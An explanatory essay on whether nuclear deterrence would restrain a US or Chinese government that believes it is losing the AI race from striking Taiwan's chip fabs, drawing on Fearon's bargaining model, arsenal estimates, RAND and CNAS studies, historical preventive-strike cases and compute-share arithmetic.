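# Nuclear deterrence and the risk of an attack on Taiwan's chip factories in a US–China AI race

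## The factories, the race and the two arsenals

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people, roughly 160 kilometres off the coast of China, which claims it as its territory. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced computer chips, which American companies need to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and they are competing to build AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

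Together these facts raise the possibility that a government that believed it was losing the AI race would attack the chip factories to slow its rival. No government has done this, so the evidence is indirect and consists of production statistics, estimates of arsenals, wargames, historical cases and a good deal of argument. The likelihood of an attack depends on how much the factories matter, what the attacker would gain, and whether fear of retaliation would restrain it when no treaty obliges the United States to defend Taiwan.

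### What a fab does

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Machines coat a wafer with light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface, add a layer of new material and begin again. After many rounds, the wafer carries hundreds of chips, each with billions of transistors (tiny switches) and the wiring between them. One wafer can spend three months in the fab. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the fab filters its air. The machines also tolerate almost no vibration.

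Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The labels no longer give the physical size of every feature, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Leading-edge chips are made with the newest processes. In late 2026 the newest in commercial production is the 2-nanometre process, which brought in 8 per cent of wafer revenue at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in the third quarter. Most AI processors are made with the slightly older 3- and 5-nanometre processes.

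### Why the work gathered in Taiwan

The companies that sell AI chips mostly don't make them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips that TSMC manufactures. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, they do this because manufacturing at close to the scale of single atoms is so difficult that buying from TSMC is easier than reproducing its engineers' knowledge.

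TSMC started in 1987, with Taiwanese government money, as a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs and sells none of its own, so customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor. Their orders paid for the next generation of equipment, and every extra wafer gave the engineers practice at raising the share of chips that work. Rivals found it increasingly hard to keep up, and the American foundry GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, Market Business News reported, and a newcomer would have to spend on a similar scale before it had any customers.

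Suppliers also grew up around the fabs. Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to Sherry Hsiao in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. TSMC is now also building fabs in Arizona, but J. Travis Mosier, a former US Commerce Department official, expects it to keep "the crown jewels in Taiwan" (AmCham Taiwan, *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?*, 2026).

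Taiwan's share depends on what one counts. TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9 per cent, and China's largest foundry, SMIC, third with 5.4 per cent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These percentages are a poor guide to who makes AI processors, because they measure revenue from everything a company sells, including old and new processes, phone chips and AI chips, and wafers from both Arizona and Taiwan.

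Production of cutting-edge AI chips is much more concentrated. TSMC makes nearly all of them, the Taipei Times (2026) reported from the 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical survey of the field. That share includes chips from TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan. Taiwan itself is usually said to make more than 90 per cent of leading-edge chips. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* repeats this figure without defining "leading-edge" or saying whether the percentage refers to chips, wafers or sales, so it is probably best read as "nearly all" rather than as a precise measurement.

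### From wafers to computing power

An AI company can't use a finished wafer on its own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three inputs to an AI processor: logic chips, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The logic chip, cut from a 3- or 5-nanometre wafer, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of them from South Korean companies, sit next to it and hold the numbers it works on. Advanced packaging mounts logic and memory on a shared base with very short connections between them, so that the processor spends less time idle, waiting for data. TSMC makes the logic wafers and does the packaging, under the name CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). A shortage of any one input holds up the finished processor.

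A chip made in an American fab may still depend on Taiwan for packaging. Jacobs recounts in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that when Nvidia celebrated its first AI wafer from TSMC's Arizona plant, the chips on it still had to cross the Pacific to be packaged.

Manufacturers then mount the packaged processors in servers, and operators link thousands of servers in data centres with the electricity and cooling to run them. These data centres supply AI compute, the computing power for training AI systems (adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well) and running them. A developer with more compute can train larger models, try more ideas at once and run more copies of a finished system.

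Analysts often measure compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia processor from 2022. Total compute has reached about 17.1 million H100 equivalents and has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to the AI Index, as reported by the Taipei Times. If that pace held over the latest year counted, roughly 70 per cent of that compute was less than a year old. An AI company's position therefore depends heavily on the chips it has recently received from the fabs.

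### Where the race stands

The United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, neither of which yet exists in any agreed form. AGI is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, so that one system could work as an accountant, a chip designer and a military planner about as well as a professional in each job. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all of these tasks, such as a system that could out-invent every weapons laboratory in the world. Below, a "losing power" means a state, either the United States or China, whose leaders believe their rival will reach AGI or superintelligence first.

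American models are ahead in late 2026. In her September article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Hsiao writes that people generally put the lead at months rather than years, but she says its true size is hard to assess and gives no single measured figure. She writes that the gap appears to have narrowed since May, and points to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that unsettled Washington and Wall Street after its release in July.

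The gap between American and Chinese models is hard to measure, partly because of the method. Analysts express it in months by taking the best Chinese model's score on a test and finding how long ago an American model first reached it. The answer depends on the test and covers only models that people outside the company can examine. American critics also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, using American models. If they are right, some of the apparent closeness depends on having American models to copy, and copying would not put a Chinese company ahead.

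In hardware the gap is plainer. Nvidia accounts for 60 per cent of the computing power in the AI Index's total, with Google and Amazon next and China's Huawei contributing a small share. China's three largest foundries together took about 8.5 per cent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They have added a great deal of capacity, mostly for older kinds of chip, while the growth in demand has been at the advanced end. (Chinese companies also use foreign chips, so these figures understate the compute they actually have.)

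The US and China look close in AI models but far apart in chips. A Chinese leader could conclude from the gap in chips that time favours the Americans, and an American leader could conclude from Kimi K3 that a lead of a few months may not last. Either could act on that belief even if it were wrong.

### Taiwan's political status

Taiwan governs itself, with an elected president and legislature and its own army and currency. It is formally the Republic of China, whose government ruled the mainland until it lost a civil war to the Communists and retreated to the island in 1949. The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan. Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan diplomatically. The United States stopped doing so in 1979 but still sells it weapons. Beijing regards the island as part of its territory and does not rule out taking it by force (La Nouvelle Tribune, *La Chine dépense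 plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements*, 2026). In late December 2025, Chinese forces held live-fire exercises around Taiwan that simulated a blockade of its main ports. US intelligence agencies nonetheless judged in March 2026 that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Bombing the fabs to slow a rival's AI programme would be a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel made such an attack in 1981, when it bombed a reactor in Iraq that it feared would one day be used to make nuclear weapons. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, hits an enemy who seems about to strike.

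Deterrence means discouraging an attack, and it takes two basic forms. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to hurt the attacker in return, as when the United States threatened to destroy Soviet cities if Soviet missiles fell on American ones. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. If Taiwan lines its coast with anti-ship missiles, a Chinese admiral has reason to expect an invasion fleet to sink before it lands. Extended deterrence is a threat to retaliate for an attack on someone else, such as the American promise during the Cold War to fight for West Germany. This threat is harder to make believable because the protector has to risk its own cities to defend another country.

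The threat of nuclear retaliation works only if the victim can still retaliate after being attacked. A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and respond with nuclear weapons has a second-strike capability. Missile submarines can provide this because they can stay hidden at sea while bombs destroy their home port. When two states both have this capability, neither can attack the other with nuclear weapons and survive. This condition is called mutual assured destruction (MAD), and the standard example is the United States and the Soviet Union from the 1960s onward.

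### The two arsenals

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the most complete recent count of nuclear weapons. All its figures are estimates for January 2026.

| Warheads | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed (on missiles or at bases with operational forces) | 1,770 | about 34 |
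| In storage | 1,930 | 586 |
| Military stockpile (deployed plus stored) | 3,700 | 620 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | none |
| Total | 5,042 | 620 |

The figure of 34 is the least certain in the table. It is based partly on what American officials have privately told the researchers about Chinese submarine patrols, and Kristensen and Korda consider it quite uncertain.

The Pentagon's count is close to SIPRI's. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (December 2025) puts China's stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 and projects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It was still the latest edition in November 2026, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 warheads during 2025, whereas reaching 1,000 in 2030 would take between 76 and 95 a year. That shortfall may not mean much, because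 two estimates with the same lead authors differ by as much as SIPRI's estimated growth for all of 2025. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, July 2026) puts the stockpile at approximately 600, about 20 below SIPRI's figure. However, the Pentagon also reports slower production in 2024.

Even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the present American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). China's reasons for wanting the extra warheads are disputed. Many in Washington think it is rushing to reach nuclear parity with the United States. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) that the size of the force has instead depended, since the 1960s, on whom China's leaders consider their main adversary.

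Deterrence depends more on how many warheads would survive an attack than on the total. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 970 American warheads are aboard submarines, and no country is known to be able to destroy all of those submarines at once. China's warheads are more vulnerable because it keeps most of them apart from their launchers in peacetime. It has been working to reduce that vulnerability. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, keeps missile submarines on near-continuous patrol, and is building a warning system that would let it launch before incoming warheads land.

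Suppose an American first strike and missile defences together stopped 95 per cent (an invented figure) of China's 620 warheads. About 31 would get through, enough to destroy many of the largest American cities. An American president could hope to stop more than 95 per cent but could not count on it. It seems fair, then, to treat the two countries as being in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD), though a lopsided one that looks less secure from Beijing than from Washington.

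China has also promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use, which it repeated in a white paper in November 2025. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so any nuclear deterrence of an attack on its fabs would have to be extended deterrence, with the threat coming from the United States.

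## Why a state that believes it is losing might attack

War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should do better by settling for roughly that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. One reason is that governments hide their weaknesses and exaggerate their resolve, so they misjudge each other. Another, which remains even when nobody misjudges anything, is that a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its strength later.

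### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose American companies are a year away from superintelligence and Chinese leaders know it. The American president promises that the United States won't use it to dictate terms to China on trade, the South China Sea or Taiwan. He may mean it, but no court can hold him or his successors to the promise, and once they have superintelligence they can demand things China would have refused a year earlier. Chinese leaders can foresee this. If they expect the later settlement to be bad enough, fighting now may look better than waiting.

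A state in this position fears, in Fearon's words, "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. It can fear this without thinking its rival is especially greedy or hostile, because any government with more bargaining power would be tempted to use it.

Fearon illustrates this with Germany in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, although a stronger Russia might never have attacked them. It could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, and leaders in Berlin and Vienna thought this might destabilise the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a war, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep the promise later. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders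 seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of decline made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't.

The problem is worse when the disputed asset is itself a source of power. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights, high ground on the border of Israel and Syria that gives its holder an advantage in the next dispute. Powell (2006) later argued that the same mechanism is behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over such assets. Taiwan's fabs are also a source of power. If Washington let China buy more of their best chips to keep the peace, China would bargain from a stronger position afterwards, but the American lead in computing power may keep growing if Washington refuses.

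Chips are easier to divide than an asset such as a hilltop, because a government can license chip exports by the batch. This favours a deal. According to Fearon, a dispute over an asset that affects the balance of power leads to war only if the two sides can't keep adjusting that balance by trading small pieces of the asset.

### When attacking pays

Fearon turned the argument about rising states into a small model. A rising state and a declining state disagree over something worth 1 a year to whoever gets all of it. Each year the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts what is left or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. In the AI race the losing power is the declining state, and its choice depends on four numbers:

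- p1 is the rising state's chance of winning a war this year.
- p2 is its chance next year and in every later year, which is higher.
- c is what war would cost the declining state, as a share of the yearly stake and paid every year. (Fearon uses a single payment, which one can spread over the years in this way.)
- d is the discount factor, meaning how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now.

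If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p1, so it can expect 1 − p1 − c a year.

If it waits, the most it can hope for this year is the whole stake, since a rising state that wants to avoid war until it is stronger may concede everything for the moment. From next year the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. That leaves the declining state with exactly what it would get by fighting at that point, 1 − p2 − c a year. This year carries a weight of 1 − d and all later years together carry a weight of d. Attacking is therefore better than waiting when

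1 − p1 − c > (1 − d) + d·(1 − p2 − c)

which simplifies to

d·p2 − p1 > (1 − d)·c

The left side is roughly the power that the declining state expects to lose. The right side is the cost of war multiplied by a number that is close to zero for a patient government. The cost counts for so little because the declining state can't avoid it by waiting, as a rising state that knows its rival dreads war will demand more.

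The formula can give absurd results, though. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that d is 0.95, p1 is 0.5 and p2 is 0.8. The left side is then 0.26 and the right side is 0.05 times c, so the declining state should go to war even if the damage it suffers is five times the value of everything in dispute.

The trouble is in the term 1 − p2 − c, the share that the rising state leaves its rival. When c exceeds 1 − p2 this share is negative, and nobody can take more than everything. The rising state can push its rival down to zero but no lower. Waiting is then worth 1 − d, which is the value of this one last good year, and attacking is better when 1 − p1 − c > 1 − d, or

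d − p1 > c

Fearon doesn't work out this case, but it follows from his payoffs. With d at 0.95 and p1 at 0.5, war is worthwhile for the declining state only if it costs less than 45 per cent of the stake. The rising state's future strength no longer affects this limit, because once it can take everything, further strength gains it nothing. The limit still depends heavily on the present balance of power. A declining state with an 80 per cent chance of winning today could accept a cost of up to 75 per cent of the stake, while one with a 20 per cent chance could accept only 15 per cent.

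Nuclear weapons affect c more than anything else does. If the leaders of a losing power were certain that an attack would bring nuclear retaliation, they would gain by attacking only if the harm from nuclear war were less than 45 per cent of the stake. Losing the race would have to look more than twice as bad to them as a nuclear war, and few leaders seem likely to believe that.

In practice, leaders would be guessing at the odds of nuclear war, and the expected harm is the harm of nuclear war multiplied by its probability. If losing the race seems as bad as nuclear war, an attack is worthwhile as long as the chance of nuclear war stays below 45 per cent. If nuclear war seems ten times as bad as losing, the chance has to stay below 4.5 per cent. Both figures ignore the other harms an attack would bring the attacker. So a leader who thinks nuclear retaliation fairly likely has no reason to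 attack unless losing the race seems about as bad as nuclear war.

The calculation probably overstates the appeal of bombing fabs. In the model, winning a war settles the dispute for good, whereas destroying the fabs would only delay the rival's success until someone rebuilt them or made the chips elsewhere. If each period is a year and the discount factor stays the same, a strike certain to delay the rival by three years would be worth at most about 14 per cent of the stake, so it would make sense only if the attacker's expected losses were no greater than that. The delay is worth more if the attacker can use it to overtake its rival, which is presumably what a Chinese planner would be counting on.

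### The odds of an attack over AGI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to gauge how likely a preventive attack is. They assumed that progress towards AGI would continue and asked what governments would do about it. They listed variables that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war and examined three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to fighting. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also thought that a state was more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

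By October 2025 RAND had published a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Its findings are nearly the same, but one change in wording matters for Taiwan. The later abstract compares the likelihood of two kinds of preventive *attack*, rather than two kinds of preventive *war* as in the working paper, but the reassuring finding is still that the probability of *war* is low. A limited strike on a factory might not lead to a war, so someone could accept that finding and still worry about a strike.

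The later version has four variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well the available forms of attack would work, what those attacks would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reproduces them. Fearon's condition already includes the expected shift and the cost. It also partly covers the effectiveness of an attack, since an attack that is likely to fail means a high p1. The perceived inevitability of conflict is new. A government that expects to fight its rival anyway has less to lose by starting early.

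According to the same version, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. I don't expect it to be common for leaders to hold all four beliefs at once, so a low overall estimate of the risk is plausible.

The variables also suggest why a state is more likely to attack to defend a monopoly on AGI than to catch up. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, so it knows what it would lose if a rival caught up, and it may expect its new weapons to reduce its losses in a war. A state that is behind would have to rely on a forecast of what AGI could do. This is mildly good news for Taiwan, because the more likely attacker would already have won the race, and if that country were the United States, it would have no reason to bomb the fabs that supply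 its own companies.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same theory. It applies Fearon's article to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it, mostly because of the commitment problem. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what leaders will believe. If superintelligence will be decisive and leaders will recognise this in time, most of the condition for attack is already in place. RAND's lower estimate gives more weight to the possibility that leaders will doubt superintelligence would be decisive.

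There is some evidence that beliefs of this kind change what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after an AGI arrived. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants didn't have to live with the consequences, so this is weak evidence about what a president would do.

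Fearon himself thinks the fear is misplaced. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so a rival's lead doesn't justify an attack. Elsewhere in the collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Both can be right, in which case the danger comes from leaders who wrongly believe that AGI would free a rival from that threat.

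Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how powerful AI may become or to keep fairly quiet, since believing that AI may become so powerful could itself make war more likely. Keeping quiet looks impractical in late 2026, because the heads of AI companies routinely make such claims in public.

### Beijing's reasons

China had reasons to want Taiwan long before the race to build AGI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that AI adds another. The "silicon shield" is the idea that China won't attack Taiwan because its own economy needs Taiwanese chips. American export controls have weakened that protection by cutting China off from the most advanced chips, so an attack would now do relatively more damage to the American AI industry than to China's.

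Powers-Riggs and Bresnick then describe how the pressure to attack could build. Chinese AI companies already complain of chip shortages. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had to delay a model for lack of compute. If Chinese leaders came to think the United States was about to gain a permanent lead, seizing Taiwan would offer them both unification and a more even AI race. That opportunity would shrink as TSMC's fabs abroad became able to operate without Taiwan.

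The timing adds to the concern. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and some American AI executives expect AGI at around that time. The Communist Party holds its next congress in late 2027, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. However, the closeness of these dates is only weak evidence that China will attack, and Xi's order does not mean he has decided to invade.

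Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are careful about how far they take this. They call Taiwan's status fundamentally a political matter for China and expect politics to remain the main consideration. They also list reasons for Xi to hold back:

- China's economy is fragile, with high youth unemployment and a troubled property market.
- The armed forces have little combat experience and have gone through corruption scandals.
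- Chinese leaders may think that the excitement about AGI is exaggerated.

The political motive and the AI motive also conflict when the target is the fabs. A government that wants to rule Taiwan would rather take its most valuable industry intact, and it would have to govern the people whose livelihoods it had bombed. Destroying the fabs would be acceptable if its only aim were to slow the Americans. So Powers-Riggs and Bresnick make a better case for AI as one more reason to invade or blockade Taiwan than for a strike on the fabs alone. Such a strike makes sense for Beijing mainly if it has given up on getting the fabs or thinks the race is too urgent to wait for them.

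### What Chinese leaders believe

None of this leads to an attack unless Chinese leaders think that AGI is coming and that losing the race to it would be a disaster. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), starts from the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. That premise is open to dispute, partly because many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will ever scale to superintelligence.

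The most recent broad assessment, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. It considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and finds that the approach is best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick had similarly noted a year earlier that China was concentrating on putting AI to use in areas such as robotics.

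China's leaders probably aren't convinced that their survival depends on reaching AGI first. If they were, they would probably organise their whole AI policy around that goal, and they haven't, though this is a judgement by outsiders about a secretive government. Beliefs can change faster than policy, and a sudden American breakthrough might change theirs within weeks.

The evidence on military plans is also mildly reassuring. The US intelligence assessment of March 2026 found no current invasion plan and contains no sign that Beijing feels it is running out of time. But a missile strike on a few industrial sites would take much less preparation than an invasion, so the absence of an invasion plan is little evidence against such a strike. The Straits Times noted in April that bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 20 per cent, a figure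 that reflects their mood more than any special knowledge.

The belief that AGI would be decisive is easier to find in Washington. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote officials from both parties who said that the United States couldn't risk letting China reach AGI first. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise on the circumstances in which it might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Stokes writes that if China were about to win, Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres involved. An American government that thought it was losing would therefore consider targets in China, which can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

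### Four earlier cases

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States expected China to test a bomb soon. President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials kept studying the options, but a State Department analysis in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

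Five years later, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed the facilities. By then China had a small number of nuclear weapons, enough to threaten Soviet cities in the Far East though probably not Moscow. The Soviet Union didn't attack, and the two governments began border talks in October. Historians still disagree about whether the threat was serious or was meant to frighten China into negotiating.

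In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran. But some historians argue that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret weapons programme.

A country without nuclear weapons can still do serious damage in response to an attack. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities. Iran, which had uranium enriched to near weapons grade but no bomb, fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. When fighting resumed in 2026, Iran effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

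| Target and possible attacker | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Did it have a nuclear-armed ally? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, by the United States (1963–64) | No | The Soviet Union, on paper | No attack |
| China, by the Soviet Union (1969) | Yes, on a small scale | No | No attack |
| Iraq, by Israel (1981) | No | No | Attack |
| Iran, by Israel and the United States (2025–26) | No | No | Attack |

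The only target that could have retaliated with nuclear weapons escaped attack, as the cost term in Fearon's model would predict. But four well-known cases can't prove much, and China also escaped attack in 1964, when it had no bomb. The American officials who feared a nuclear-armed China and studied the prospect closely decided that they could tolerate it, and they were right. A Chinese government might likewise decide that it could tolerate American superintelligence.

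Nuclear programmes also gave potential attackers a clear threshold to act on. According to Jack Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they take a state across a military threshold, and the nuclear threshold is the clearest example. AGI may have no such threshold. CNAS raises the possibility that it will arrive gradually and out of sight, in which case a losing power might never recognise when it had to act, or might act much too early because of a false alarm.

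Taiwan's position most resembles China's in 1964. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and its nuclear-armed partner, the United States, may or may not fight for it. The resemblance is far from exact, because by 1964 Moscow had little wish to see the Chinese programme succeed, while the American AI industry can't do without Taiwan's fabs. In all four cases, the facilities also belonged to the country whose rise the attacker feared, whereas China would be bombing Taiwan to slow the United States.

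## What losing the fabs would do to each side's computing power

Bombing Taiwan's fabs would stop the supply of new AI chips but leave the chips already in use untouched. Most of those are in data centres in the United States, and an attacker could destroy them only by attacking the United States. The American setback would therefore depend on how much of the country's future computing power relies on chips not yet shipped from Taiwan.

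Estimates of the American share of AI compute agree fairly well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to track chips, puts 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the American share at roughly 75 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also gives 75 per cent for the United States, with 15 per cent for China, but covers only the large systems in one dataset. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which is less than either estimate of the share located in China. Smuggled chips, which are hard to assign to an owner, probably explain part of the difference.

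### An invented example

Suppose the leader in the race has 100 units of computing power and would add another 100 over the next year, 90 of them from Taiwan. Its rival has 15 units and would add 10 from its own fabs. These numbers are invented.

| | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 15 | 6.7 to 1 |
| After a year without a strike | 200 | 25 | 8 to 1 |
| After a year with a strike | 110 | 25 | 4.4 to 1 |
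| The same, if half the rival's new chips also depended on Taiwan | 110 | 20 | 5.5 to 1 |
| The same, if all of them did | 110 | 15 | 7.3 to 1 |

The leader loses 90 of the 200 units it would have had without the strike, or 45 per cent. The relative gap narrows as long as the rival loses a smaller percentage of its units. In this example the rival can lose at most 10 of its 25 units, or 40 per cent, so a strike narrows the gap even if all the rival's new chips come from Taiwan, though the benefit in that case is tiny.

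The leader stays well ahead in every row. Even if the strike cut off all its new chips, including those from fabs at home, the leader would still have 100 units of computing power to the rival's 25.

### From the first weeks to the fifth year

Data centres would keep growing for a short while after a strike. The attacker would destroy whatever was still in the fabs, but finished processors in warehouses, on aircraft and in half-built servers abroad would still reach their buyers. Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects chip inventories to run out within weeks if a blockade stopped exports. AI companies are unlikely to have large reserves, because American cloud companies already have growing backlogs of orders for Nvidia's newest processors.

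After the strike, both sides would have to rely mainly on the chips they had already installed, and the leader would have trouble replacing those that failed. Suppose, to continue the example, that a tenth of each side's chips fail every year and that each side can add 10 units a year without Taiwan. The leader would lose 10 units and gain 10, so it would stay at about 100. The rival would grow to about 24 units after one year, 31 after two and 50 after five. Even if nobody had rebuilt the fabs by then, the leader would still have twice as much computing power as its rival.

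Operators often retire a chip that still works because a newer one does more with the same electricity. If no newer chips were coming, they would keep the old ones running.

The leading AI developers could also take over chips that other customers use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI compute serves other purposes. A government that thought the race was urgent could move some of those chips from, say, advertising systems to the developer closest to superintelligence. That developer's computing power might keep growing for a year or more after the national total stopped growing. China could do the same, but it has far fewer chips to move.

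### Fabs and packaging outside Taiwan

Chipmakers are building more fabs in the United States. TSMC has committed more than $50 billion to three plants in Arizona, Jacobs reports. Under pressure from the Trump administration, it has also agreed to add four more by 2028 and buy land for at least another five. Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Taylor, Texas, where Tesla is its first major customer. Intel is expanding in Arizona and may build a $100 billion campus in Ohio. By 2030 these projects should raise American chipmaking capacity by about half, but the country would still account for only about 10 per cent of world output.

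That percentage covers chips of every kind, so it isn't a direct measure of AI processors. For AI processors, the type of fab matters as much as the number of fabs. TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and that process suits Nvidia's Blackwell processors. The newer Rubin processors use a 3-nanometre process. At the start of 2026, TSMC planned to bring that process to Arizona in the second half of 2027.

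President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the new US fabs will make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, partly because Arizona is short of labour and water.

Packaging is the tighter limit in the short run. If Arizona's wafers still have to go to Taiwan to become finished processors, they couldn't be finished once Taiwan's packaging plants were lost. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on a large plant in Arizona in October 2025 but didn't plan to start production until early 2028. Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico, and customers could move some work there, though they would have to adapt their designs. Replacement plants would also have to make bigger packages for each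 new generation of processors. TSMC plans to go from packages in 2026 that are about 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once to packages 14 times that area in 2028. So the 10 units that the leader gets from elsewhere in the invented example may be too high an estimate for the first year after a strike.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips, and SMIC is the country's most advanced foundry. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's estimated output in H100 equivalents is 880,000, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

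Domino Theory, an online magazine, puts Huawei's 2025 production at roughly 200,000 chips, while Epoch AI puts it at 800,000. Even the higher estimate leaves Huawei far behind, and it is easier to check because Epoch AI publishes its model.

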